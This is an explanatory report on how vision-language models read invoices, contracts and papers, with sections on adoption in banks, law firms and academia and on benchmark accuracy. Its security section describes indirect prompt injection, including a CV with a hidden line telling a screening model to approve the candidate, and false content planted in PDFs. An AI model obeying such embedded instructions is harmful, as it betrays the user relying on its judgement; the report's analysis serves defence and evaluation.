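# Vision-language models for documents in finance, law and academia: adoption, reliability and security

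## How does a vision-language model read a document?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give it a picture of a page and ask what it costs to end a contract early, or which quarter in a chart had the highest revenue, and it writes an answer. The models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini work this way, as do models that anyone can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Older document software began with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into machine-readable characters. A VLM can skip that step and work from the picture itself, so it has access to things that the characters leave out, such as the columns of a table, the slope of a line in a chart, a signature or a crossed-out word.

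A vision-language model often receives a document's text along with images of its pages, and sometimes it receives only the text. This depends on the ingestion stack, the software that converts an uploaded file into the text or images a model receives.

### The parts of the model

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical VLM as having a vision encoder, a language model and a connector between them.

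The vision encoder first cuts the page image into a grid of small squares called patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives 16 × 16 pixels as a common size. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). It then runs the vectors through layers of self-attention, a calculation that adjusts each vector based on all the others. After these layers, the vector for a patch with a digit in it also contains some information about the surrounding column and page.

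A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a different kind of vector, called an embedding. The connector is a small network that converts the image vectors into the kind the language model uses. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the language model takes in the converted patches alongside the user's question "exactly as if they were token embeddings". The researchers trained only the connector, and the language model had learned from text alone.

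Most designs also combine patches into fewer tokens, which affects small print. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens. Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *VTCBench* (2025) gives its token count as height × width ÷ (16 × 16 × 4), or 784 tokens for an image of the same size. One Gemma 3 token therefore covers a square 56 pixels wide, and one Qwen3-VL token a square 32 pixels wide. If an A4 page is scaled so that its long side is 896 pixels, ten-point type is about 11 pixels high, and one Gemma 3 token has to represent roughly four lines of ten characters each.

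Using more tokens per page helps but costs more. Qwen3-VL accepts images at their original resolution, so an A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch takes about 2,100 tokens by the same formula. For Gemini 3, Google Cloud's *Document understanding* lists settings of 280, 560 and 1,120 tokens for PDFs, with 560 as the default. Two people can therefore give the same model quite different amounts of detail from the same page.

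The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. If v stands for the visual tokens, x for the text of the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the successive tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

P(y | v, x) = P(y₁ | v, x) × P(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × P(y₃ | v, x, y₁, y₂) × …

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model is trained to predict only text tokens, not visual ones. When it transcribes a number, it generates a likely next token based on the page and everything it has written so far, rather than copying each digit. Traditional OCR works character by character and, as Lee and colleagues point out, has no language model to override what is on the page, but a VLM can write something more plausible than the actual text.

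VLMs learn to read from large numbers of examples, many of them labelled by other models. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL on 30 million OCR samples. Specialised OCR models produced the first labels and an earlier Qwen model refined them, with no human annotation. Qwen3-VL may well have learned some of those models' mistakes. The team also used about seven million documents to teach document parsing, which means converting a page into structured text, tables and formulas in the right reading order.

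### One invoice, three routes

In an invented example, Larkfield Paper sends a customer a one-page PDF invoice. The supplier's name appears only in its logo. The page below the logo contains a table of items, a net amount of £4,000.00, tax of £800.00, a total of £4,800.00, and the account number for payment, GB00 OLMO 2040 0010 0507 08. The customer has already paid, and a clerk has added a red PAID stamp to the file as an image, which covers the total and runs through the 8. A colleague who doesn't know the invoice has been paid uploads the file and asks how much the company owes, to whom, and into which account, and the correct answer is that it owes nothing.

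**Extracting the text layer.** Most PDFs made on a computer contain a layer of machine-readable text, which software can extract and pass to a language model without producing an image. The instructions that draw the page identify each character by a code. A viewer turns these codes into shapes, and an extraction program separately turns them into text. For the invoice, extraction gives the exact account number, including which characters are zeros and which are the letter O. It also gives the exact total, because the stamp is a picture and doesn't change the stored characters. But the extracted text omits both the stamp and the logo, so the model receives what looks like an unpaid bill for £4,800.00 with no named sender, and the company may pay twice. The table rows may also arrive in the order the file stores them, which can differ from the order a person reads them. If the clerk had printed,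 stamped and scanned the page, there might be no text layer. Extraction also works only if the extracted text matches the drawn page, and *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the PDF standard does not require this.

In **OCR followed by a language model**, the software first renders the file as the page image that a person sees. An OCR program then recognises the characters and passes them on as text. This works on scans and photographs of paper. The program probably picks up the word PAID, and perhaps the name in the logo if the lettering is plain, but the red strokes may make it misread the 8 in the total as a 3. OCR errors pass straight through to the language model, as *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) notes, and the model has no image to check them against. Layout, font styles, logos and table structure are often lost too. The model might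 receive a line containing the total's label, the word PAID and £4,300.00, with nothing to show that PAID is a stamp. A capable model could still detect the misread total, because 4,000 and 800 do not add up to 4,300.

**Reading the page image directly.** A VLM that receives the rendered page gets the logo, the ruled table and the stamp in visual form, so it has the best chance of answering that the company has already paid. It may still misread the total, because the patches under the stamp mix red ink with black digits. *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced this effect in one document model, mPLUG-DocOwl2: a visible mark changed the vectors of the patches it covered, and with them how much attention the model gave to those parts of the page. The account number is hard to read for a different reason, which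 is that its characters look alike and nothing else on the page helps a model guess it. In *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025), a benchmark of multimodal models on invoices, the bank account number was by far the weakest field even on clean pages, and models misread zeros as the letters O or U.

Page images nevertheless do well in overall comparisons. On the same invoice benchmark, models did consistently better with the image than with a text conversion of it. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study from SAP and Stanford, tested models on business documents and found that strong ones did about as well from the image alone as with OCR output added. But an overall score averages over fields, and one wrong character in an account number is as bad as ten. For such fields, a text layer that matches the page is hard to beat, which is a good reason to give a model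 both the image and the text.

### What products actually send to the model

Many products give the model both an image of each page and the page's extracted text. Anthropic's programming interface (API) does this for PDFs, according to the company's *PDF support* page, and OpenAI's *File inputs* page describes the same arrangement. For Word and PowerPoint files, OpenAI's API extracts only the text, so a chart in a Word report doesn't reach the model unless the user first converts the report to PDF. Google advertises "native vision" for PDFs on its *Document understanding* page, but with Gemini 3 it also extracts any text embedded in the file and gives it to the model.

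In consumer apps, whether the model processes a document's images can depend on the file's length and where the user uploads it. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude analyses both text and visual elements in files of up to 100 pages, but only text in files of 101 to 1,000 pages. Adding ten pages of annexes to a 95-page contract would therefore prevent Claude from seeing any of its stamps, signatures and diagrams. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT reads both text and images in a PDF attached to a conversation, but may leave out embedded images when the file is saved to a project or as the stored knowledge of a custom GPT.

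These rules also change. According to an older version of OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, ChatGPT read PDFs visually only for Enterprise customers. On every other plan, it extracted the digital text and discarded the images. A test of how ChatGPT handled PDFs in that period may not have involved vision at all.

Help pages describe all of this, but users rarely learn which route produced their answer. Liu and Ming stress that users do not usually see the extracted text either. They tested commercial services, with models current in March 2026, and found that what a model received from a PDF depended mainly on the ingestion stack. The same model could receive one version of a file through an API and another through a web chat.

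### No firm boundary between document and instructions

The language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, the visual tokens and any extracted text as one sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), which discusses outside material in general, explains that trusted instructions and untrusted documents pass through the same network layers, with no hard architectural boundary between them. The model may therefore follow a sentence in a document that reads like an instruction.

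Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, in which they place instructions in material that a model will process so that it follows those instructions instead of the user's. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. He doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because he only has to send the CV.

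The title compares this attack with an older one, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by marking in advance which part of a query is data, so that the database never runs that part as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions, because it only predicts the next token.

Developers label which text comes from the user and which comes from a document. This helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that such labels do not create a hard security boundary. One reason, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), is that models identify the source of text more by its style than by its label. That paper's experiments used text, not page images.

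*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in a model that represents instructions and data in the same space and has nothing to enforce their separation. The proof only rules out perfect prevention, so a bank cannot use it to estimate how often an attack will work. It also does not cover designs with separation built in, which researchers are still trying to develop.

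### Noise, false content and attacks

The Larkfield invoice can go wrong in three ways that need different remedies.

The stamp is noise, meaning anything unintended or incidental that makes a page harder to read. Blur, skew, coffee stains and ordinary watermarks are also noise. None of it is meant to deceive, and a cleaner scan or a better model helps.

Suppose a fraudster sends the customer a copy of the invoice with his own account number printed clearly on it. The model can read this false content perfectly and still give an answer that costs the company £4,800. A human clerk would be fooled too. Better reading can't prevent this error, so someone has to check the number against a source outside the document, for instance by telephoning the supplier.

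Content built to attack a model may give a human reader no reason for suspicion. It can be an instruction, as in the CV, a false statement that only the model receives, or an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an image calculated to make a model give a wrong output. Liu and Ming tested whether false claims stored in a PDF reached the model's answers, but not whether a model would follow instructions delivered the same way. The distinction between false claims and instructions matters for defence because a filter that detects commands would miss a wrong account number.

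Noise and attacks differ partly in intent. The same red stamp would look no different on the page if someone had put it there to get the total misread.

### Edit distance and attack success rate

Researchers often score reading errors by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. If an invoice shows 4,800.00 and the model writes 4,300.00, the edit distance is 1. Lee and colleagues convert this into a similarity score by dividing the distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1. Both strings have eight characters, so the score is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, which seems high for an error of £500. A related measure, word error rate, counts wrong, missing and extra words and divides the total by the number of words in the correct text.

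The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts in which it has its intended effect. Each study defines success in its own way, and the definition can change the result a great deal. Suppose an attacker prepares 20 invoices and a tester submits each one ten times. In 10 of the 200 attempts the model gives the attacker's account number, a success rate of 5%. If those 10 successes fall on 10 different invoices, half of the invoices worked at least once, and a study that counts by invoice will report 50%. Liu and Ming use the second approach for their main results, treating a technique as successful against a service if it works in at least one of ten calls. Neither figure is the share of documents that contain an attack, because, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* argues, a model can take in an injected instruction and still carry on with the user's task.

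## Why are finance, law and academia adopting these models?

Banks, law firms and universities already had software for reading documents, and much of it works well on the layouts its developers planned for. These institutions are drawn to VLMs because they keep receiving documents in other layouts, and because some of the information they need isn't text. However, adoption is patchier than the announcements suggest. Many of the AI tools that banks and courts now use may read only extracted text, and some companies that tried VLMs still use OCR alongside them.

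### Where OCR, templates and rules fall short

Doubleword's *OCR and the Bitter Lesson* describes the older kind of document pipeline, which the company used to build. One program finds the blocks on a page, such as paragraphs, tables and headers. OCR reads the text in them, and another program turns each table into rows and columns. Hand-written rules then put the pieces into reading order, and other rules handle conflicts between the earlier steps' outputs. Doubleword says such systems can be excellent.

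However, the rules need constant upkeep. Suppose Larkfield Paper's customer uses a template that takes the amount owed from whatever number follows the word "Total". If Larkfield relabels that line "Amount due", the template returns nothing, or picks up a subtotal, until someone rewrites it. A company with 500 suppliers may need hundreds of templates. The consulting firm AlixPartners had this problem when it extracted data from nearly 3,500 financial statements from 9 banks and 24 brokerages, each with its own format. According to AlixPartners' *A Legal Game-changer* (2025), its staff began by writing database scripts by hand, and some pages had faded text or stamps covering key figures.

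Tables without ruled lines are difficult because the meaning of an entry depends on its position. In an annual report, a figure may belong to 2024 only because it sits under that heading, and an indented row may be part of the row above. OCR returns the words and usually their coordinates, but column boundaries must then be estimated with a rule. A blank cell can cause a number to be assigned to the wrong year. Tick boxes have a similar problem, since the words "yes" and "no" both appear on the form and the answer is the mark beside one of them.

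Other content has no text to extract. Harvey, which sells an AI assistant to law firms, says text extraction handles charts, floor plans, handwritten notes and signature pages badly. Harvey's *Building Image Understanding for Legal Documents* adds that the model can't detect what the extraction dropped and fills the gap with assumptions, so the lawyer gets an answer with no warning that content is missing.

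A company can't always rely on a PDF's text layer either. In *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs*, Evdokimov, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the technology company T-Tech. To find training material, they took about 300,000 PDFs from the public web, mostly in Russian, and compared each page's text layer with OCR output from the rendered page. Only 40% of pages passed. Some of the others had faulty character codes or were scans whose text layer came from poor OCR, although T-Tech's own OCR probably caused some of the mismatches.

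### How much of the improvement comes from vision?

A company using a VLM describes the fields it wants in words, and the same description can work on a layout the developers have never seen. T-Tech replaced separate pipelines for different documents with a single model. The model's prompt lists each field and explains how to recognise it, where it tends to appear and what to write if it is missing. To handle a new type of document, developers write a new prompt instead of a new set of rules.

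This flexibility comes from the language model as well as the vision encoder. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from the insurer John Hancock, helps to separate their contributions by comparing ways to extract four fields from 750 synthetic bank cheques. It scored each method by F1, which penalises both missing and wrong values and reaches 1 when everything is right. Microsoft's OCR with hand-written rules scored 0.395, OCR followed by GPT-4.1 scored 0.917, and GPT-4.1 working directly from the image scored 0.909. Almost all of the gain came from replacing the rules with a language model, and vision added nothing more on these cheques. But cheques have no charts or complicated tables, and the rules were deliberately simple, so a mature template system would probably score higher than they did.

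On real business documents, vision seems to help models tell one field from another. When Shen and colleagues sorted the errors of models from 2024 and 2025, image-only input produced the fewest errors in total. The models misread more characters with images than with OCR text, but they were less likely to confuse fields. This is consistent with models using the layout to identify what each number refers to. It also suggests that a company whose documents are plain paragraphs has much less to gain from a VLM than one with forms and tables.

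### What it costs

Template matching is hard to beat on price when documents have a fixed layout. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which used bank statements to score the credit of small Malaysian businesses, found that it cost effectively nothing per document. Two open document-reading VLMs, olmOCR and PaddleOCR-VL, took an average of 104 and 150 seconds, which the study describes as impractical for real-time use. Commercial models can be much quicker. Shen and colleagues estimated times ranging from 1.4 seconds a page for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 7 seconds for Claude 3 Opus. Their estimated prices ranged from about a tenth of a cent to five cents a page across the models they tested. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

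Large collections can also exceed what a model can read at once. *Scaling Beyond Context* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, assumes about 1,000 visual tokens per page. At that rate, a collection of 40,000 pages comes to roughly 40 million tokens, while the models it discusses typically accept between 128,000 and a million at once. Developers address this with visual document retrieval, in which software searches a collection of page images and gives the best matches to a VLM to answer from. The answer then also depends on whether the search found the right page.

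Evdokimov and colleagues worked out when a VLM is cheaper than the people it replaces. Let *x* be the cost of having a person find and type in one field. From three months of records on 50 workers, they estimated that confirming a correct suggestion costs 0.3*x*, and that correcting a wrong one costs 1.1*x*, because the worker has to notice the mistake first. If the model's suggestions are right with probability *p*, the expected cost of a field is

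c = 0.3*x* × *p* + 1.1*x* × (1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.9 this comes to 0.38*x*, a saving of 62% before computing costs. The break-even point, where *c* equals *x*, is *p* = 0.125, so on this estimate even a model that is wrong seven times out of eight doesn't take workers extra time. Workers don't check fields that the model gets right at least 95% of the time.

By this method, T-Tech's model cut expected costs by 82% on one group of documents and 86% on another, compared with doing everything by hand. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model more than ten times as large, needed eight graphics processors for each copy. It would have cost about 12% more than human workers on the first group and over two and a half times as much on the second. A better model can therefore cost more than the manual work it replaces. But T-Tech did these calculations itself, and the formula assigns no cost to errors in fields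 that nobody checks. Up to 5% of the values in such a field could be wrong, which may be tolerable for a restaurant's name on a receipt but hardly for an account number.

VLMs are also less predictable. CLARA Analytics, which sells software for insurance claims, keeps a separate OCR stage partly because OCR gives the same output each time and provides a position and confidence score for the text it reads. Patel and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on cheques that were all dated 2024, and it did very well on similar cheques. When they tested it on 400 Indian-style cheques from another dataset, it gave the date 06/05/2024 for every one. A date rule that didn't fit the new cheques would more likely have returned a blank, which is easier to notice.

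### Finance

Financial firms handle prospectuses and annual reports full of tables and charts, invoices from thousands of suppliers, and loan files that mix payslips, tax certificates and bank statements. They also have to check customers' identities and company records, which often arrive as long scans. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) studies a system for these checks that uses OCR and a search step to select pages before a VLM reads them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers in FinTech*, cite an estimate that financial analysts spend over 40% of their working hours collecting data and converting it between formats.

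T-Tech's system is a clear example of a VLM reading page images in production. The company's platform processes hundreds of millions of documents a year, including invoices, tax certificates, receipts and court judgments, but Evdokimov and colleagues do not say what share of these the VLM handles. Human workers confirm or correct the weaker fields and fill in the weakest from scratch.

Several banks have announced similar tools without saying whether the models look at images:

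- **Westpac, in production.** The Australian bank told a conference in 2026 that AI agents extract data from payslips, run the calculations and check the results against its lending policy, and that a banker then reviews the output. It processes over 32,000 payslips a week. According to iTnews' *Westpac plugs five AWS AI agents into core lending processes*, another agent classifies the spending in bank statements.
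- **ING, moving from pilot to live use.** The Dutch bank piloted a mortgage agent in March 2026 that gathers and checks documents, and was preparing to put it into live use when Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process* appeared. An employee makes the final decision.
- **Customers Bank, in a pilot.** The Pennsylvania bank has used AI to close commercial loans in 7 days, against a usual 30 to 60, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026). Its parent company said in October that it was scaling the process up.

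The evidence on time saved comes mostly from organisations with an interest in the result. Westpac credits its agents with saving more than 150,000 hours, but the iTnews report doesn't give the period or explain how the bank counted them. Customers Bank's improvement depends on the usual closing time, which The Paypers' *Customers Bank signs multiyear AI deal with OpenAI* gave as 30 to 45 days, not 30 to 60. Closing a loan also involves underwriting and legal negotiation, so document reading can explain only part of any gain. Huang and colleagues tested their own research system, FinVision, which reads text, tables and chart images but still uses OCR for scanned policy documents. In their controlled study, 48 accounting and investment professionals finished tasks 51% faster on average with FinVision.

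Some researchers are also training models specifically for finance. In *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents*, Kakimoto and Yanagisawa (2026) argue that Japanese company disclosures have to be read as images because of their dense tables and multi-column pages. They joined a vision encoder to a Japanese language model, creating a model with 8.4 billion parameters, and trained it in three phases. The first taught it to connect images with Japanese text, partly using PDFs from the finance ministry, the financial regulator and the Cabinet Office. The second used 150,000 mathematics problems, and the third focused on finance again.

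The training phases interfered with one another. The model's score on a test of Japanese financial knowledge rose to 53.5 after the first phase, fell to 31.6 after the mathematics phase and recovered only to 49.6 after the finance phase. Leaving out the mathematics phase gave the best financial score, 56.2, but reduced the score on mathematical word problems from 71.6 to 59.6. A bank that wants a specialised model may therefore have to choose which skill matters more. These tests all used text input, so they don't measure how well the model reads a page.

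### Law

Lawyers have to find the important clause in a long contract, and the important exhibit among perhaps a million emails, scans and photographs. In many countries, each side in a lawsuit must give the other relevant documents, a process called disclosure or, in the United States, discovery. A document's appearance can change its legal meaning. A missing signature may mean that a contract never took effect, and text extraction can lose the line through a deleted sentence in a marked-up draft, making the sentence look like part of the current text.

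Harvey has built image reading into its assistant for such cases. The assistant examines an image only when a question calls for it, because the company found that describing every picture at upload was expensive and, without context, often inaccurate. A description written in advance may also leave out the detail a lawyer later asks about.

Law firms use Relativity's software to sort documents in litigation, and the company says its aiR Review tool analyses both extracted text and images (Relativity, 2026). It reports more than 250 customers and over 1,800 projects for its aiR products, and says they help customers finish reviews up to 85% faster, which is the best result rather than the typical one. Relativity published these figures before 2026. They cover all aiR products, so they do not show how many firms use image reading.

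Other large deployments may well work from text alone. Everlaw said in March 2026 that its Deep Dive tool, which answers lawyers' questions with citations to the evidence, held over 30 million documents from hundreds of cases less than three months after its general release. The announcement doesn't mention image reading. Some big savings didn't need a VLM either. AlixPartners used Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence, an OCR and data extraction service, on its 3,500 statements and says this cut weeks of work to days. The firm put the service's first-pass accuracy at over 80%, which could still leave almost one value in five for people to fix. It designed a separate reconciliation process to check the output.

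According to an article on Mondaq, Brazil's labour courts run an AI system called Galileu on filings, while Connecticut's courts run no AI on theirs. The same article reports that over 200,000 firms, bar associations and governments use vLex, a legal research platform, though they may not all use its AI assistant, Vincent. Researchers found a security flaw in Vincent in December 2025. In *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, Saxena (2026) reports a law professor's statement that over 60% of US federal judges have used AI at least once in their work. That figure would include a judge who once asked a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, so it is weak evidence that judges use AI to read case files.

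### Academia

Scientific papers often present their main result in a figure. A researcher combining the results of 300 studies may need numbers that appear only in plots or scanned tables, and copying them by hand can take months. A VLM can extract them much faster, but if it misreads an axis, a wrong value would enter the dataset unflagged. Journals and conferences could also use VLMs to screen submissions for missing sections or illegible figures, and reviewers could ask a VLM whether a chart supports the claim beside it.

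Search is another reason to adopt these models. Gao and colleagues write that running OCR over a large collection is slow and expensive, and that newer systems avoid it by converting each page image directly into searchable vectors. They describe HiPerRAG, which searches and reasons over millions of research papers, and CollEX, which lets people explore scientific collections that include images. In the social sciences, another system combines text and infographics from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. These are research systems, so they are weaker evidence of everyday use than T-Tech's or Westpac's production systems. Researchers have also built tests from the literature, such as SPIQA, which has 27,000 questions about the tables and figures in roughly 25,500 papers.

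### Why some organisations hold back

Most mature systems for extracting information from business documents still run OCR first, according to Shen and colleagues. For some jobs there is little reason to change. According to 8am's press release *Smarter AI for Law Firms*, 35% of the documents uploaded to the company's MyCase software are scans or other images, which users could not previously search. The company added OCR to make their text searchable. That may be all a lawyer needs to find a witness's name in a stack of scanned letters.

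Privacy limits the choice of model. T-Tech cannot send its documents to a model in the cloud because they contain personal data, so it runs its own. Small open models were not accurate enough for its work and large ones cost too much, so it trained its own version.

Lawyers also need to trace an answer back to the page, since they can't cite a contract term in court without knowing where it came from. Harvey has an image tool but relies on a specialist supplier, Reducto, to parse documents. Reducto, which has an interest in promoting its product, says Harvey chose it partly for its built-in citations to the original document, after testing general models from the leading AI companies, open-source OCR and several specialised products.

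Professionals are even more cautious when a mistake is hard to undo. Before giving documents to the other side, a legal team removes privileged ones, such as confidential advice from a lawyer, but any it misses may be disclosed. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes using a Relativity tool for this in an antitrust case, but notes that many lawyers still have people check every document because earlier software was worse at spotting privilege than relevance. Saxena reports that several San Diego judges stopped using AI tools after getting inaccurate information.

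Banks would like a reliable confidence score for each answer, so that people need check only the uncertain ones. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a study from Michigan State University and JPMorgan, tested such scores on five open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 27B. When asked to rate their own answers, the models gave about nine in ten of their wrong answers a confidence above 80%. Methods that examine a model's internal state gave more realistic estimates. Even so, the researchers could safely automate a meaningful share of the easiest benchmark but almost none of the hardest, and close to nothing when they limited errors to 5%. Larger models would probably do better, since these five averaged only 35% to 61% accuracy, depending on the benchmark.

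T-Tech measures its model's accuracy for each field on a test set and decides in advance which fields a person will check, instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. That works for a form with twelve known fields, but an analyst who asks a new question about an unfamiliar chart has no such measurements to rely on.

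## How accurately do they read clean and damaged pages?

Anyone without a fixed list of fields to test has to rely on benchmarks, which score many models on the same tasks against checked answers. Recent benchmarks suggest that models usually find facts printed in plain text, and that the better ones also handle tables. Models are much less reliable with charts, and they rarely notice without prompting that two parts of a document contradict each other. Damage to a page lowers accuracy further, though an unfamiliar layout can lower it more.

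### French investment documents

Mouilleron, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *When Tables Go Crazy*, tested models on French fund prospectuses and the standard summaries that funds publish for investors. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 drafted questions about 232 documents. A specialist in financial data checked every question and rewrote or removed 75%, leaving 1,204. The models received excerpts of up to 30 pages, while a full prospectus can exceed 600, so the test doesn't measure how well they find the right page.

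The researchers tested six open models: two sizes each of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, from 2025, and two Pixtral models from 2024. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six.

| Task | Questions | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with no image | 501 | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Tables | 488 | 51.7% | 85.8% |
| Charts | 128 | 34.4% | 61.7% |
| Conversation, given correct earlier answers | 65 | 63.1% | 86.2% |
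| Conversation, relying on the model's own earlier answers | 65 | 46.2% | 58.5% |

Mouilleron and colleagues summarise accuracy on text and tables as 85 to 90%, but only three of the six models reached 85% on tables. The text questions also don't test vision, because the researchers converted those documents to text first.

To answer a question from a table, a model mostly has to find a printed number. A chart often has no printed number for the point in question, so the model has to judge a bar's height against the axis or match a line to a colour in the legend. Qwen3-VL-32B got 61.7% of the chart questions right, and no other model reached 50%. Newer models still struggle with charts. *SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading VLMs and found that chart reading broke down in long documents. Accuracy also fell as documents got longer and when the relevant information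 came later.

The conversation questions build on one another. A user might ask for the maximum entry fee on €25,000 invested in one class of shares, and then whether another class would cost more. If the model gets the first fee wrong, it may use that figure in its next answer. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 86.2% when given the correct earlier answers, but 58.5% when it had to rely on its own. An analyst can limit these errors by checking each figure before asking a question that depends on it.

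Mouilleron and colleagues conclude that larger models do not protect against this build-up of errors. They may be right, but 65 questions are too few to establish it. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, which is as large as the gap between the best and worst models. Three language models marked the answers by majority vote, and one of them, Gemma 3 27B, was also among the models tested. The drafted questions tended to be about short facts that were easy to find, so an analyst's own questions may well be harder.

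### Figures that contradict a paper's text

In the French test, every question directed the model to something in the document. A scientific reviewer has to decide what to check, and a plot may contradict the sentence that cites it. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect such contradictions, using 31 complete manuscripts in which human reviewers had already documented one. In one manuscript, the third version of a system takes text as input according to the caption, but the diagram shows a photograph as the input.

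Six models reviewed the page images: three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), two from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers asked for an ordinary review and did not tell the models that anything was wrong. Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure, but only 47, or 3.3%, identified the contradiction, according to two AI graders, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's own reviews were among those it graded, although the graders couldn't see which model had written each review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 and identified the contradiction in 15.3% of its reviews, compared with less than 1% for the other five models combined.

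Reviews mentioned the flawed figure or table 57.9% of the time and a nearby sound one 53.6% of the time, so a mention was weak evidence that a review had spotted the flaw. The 3.3% rate is probably too high. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and could reach a decision on 19 of the reviews that the graders had accepted, but both confirmed only 10. If the same proportion held for all 47 accepted reviews, the true rate would be below 2%, although the sample is too small to be sure.

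A second experiment changed one thing at a time, with 186 reviews for each condition. The graders accepted 4.3% of reviews when the models had no hint, and 20.4% when the researchers named the flawed figure without saying that it had a flaw. Telling the models to look for contradictions did not produce a similar gain. Asking each model to pick the most important figures and check those did not either (4.8%), because the model's top three included the flawed figure only about a third of the time.

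Choosing what to check is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but even when models were told which figure to check, about four reviews in five missed the contradiction. When the contradiction was visible only in the drawn figure, models working from extracted text never found it, while models given the page images and the figure's name found it 15.8% of the time. Nobody checked the second experiment by hand, so its comparisons are more reliable than its absolute rates. For a journal editor, an AI review that reports no contradictions is very weak evidence that the figures match the text, and asking about each figure in turn would be better.

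### Legal documents

Law seems to have no close equivalent of the French test, which would be a large set of checked questions about everyday contracts and filings. Recent work is more specialised. *KhatianDoc* (2026) tests models on Bengali land records. Mahfouz's *The Legal OCR Trust Gap* uses contracts, forms and Korean criminal cases to audit models that receive a page image together with an OCR transcript. Lawyers whose software sends both to a model need to know what happens when the transcript is wrong.

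*GDP.pdf* (2026) has 100 tasks based on professional PDFs in ten fields, including law, finance and research. It describes an error that a pure reading test would miss, in which a model cites a clause that exists but does not govern the question. Suppose a lease sets a six-month notice period on page 4, and an amendment on page 31 cuts it to three months. A model that answers "six months" has read page 4 correctly but given the wrong answer, and its citation will look right to anyone who checks only that page.

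*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a document-parsing benchmark that includes 151 legal and government pages. It measures how well a model reproduces a page, not how well it answers questions. The models' scores differed more on the legal and government pages than on any other type except certificates, so a law firm's choice of model matters a good deal. The errors could also have legal consequences. On a clean page, one model changed a paragraph number, and on a damaged page, another changed the year a contract took effect.

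### The same page, clean and damaged

To separate the effect of damage from other differences between documents, PureDocBench uses three versions of the same 1,475 pages. The correct transcription of a page is the same in every version. Language models wrote the pages as web code, covering fields including finance, law, medicine and logistics, and a browser turned each one into a clean image. For the second version, software simulated damage such as fax noise, photocopier streaks and uneven lighting. The third version consists of real captures, including phone photographs of printouts, photocopies and screens, as well as screenshots compressed by social media.

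The score for each version averages three parts, each out of 100:

Overall = (text score + formula score + table score) ÷ 3

The text score is 100 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the edit distance divided by the text's length. The table score, called TEDS, treats a table as a tree of rows and cells and counts the changes needed to turn the model's tree into the correct one. A table with three rows and four columns has 16 nodes, counting the table, its three rows and its 12 cells. If the model leaves out the cell with the total, its tree needs one change, so it scores 100 × (1 − 1/16), or about 94.

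The average score of 58 models fell by 3.34 points on pages with simulated damage and by 11.61 points on real captures. The table shows the average and the scores of some of the most recent models.

| Model and release date in 2026 | Clean | Simulated damage | Real capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 58 models | 68.8 | 65.5 | 57.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 83.0 | 72.9 | 75.3 |
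| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July) | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August) | 80.5 | 78.9 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 74.2 | 71.7 | 61.6 |
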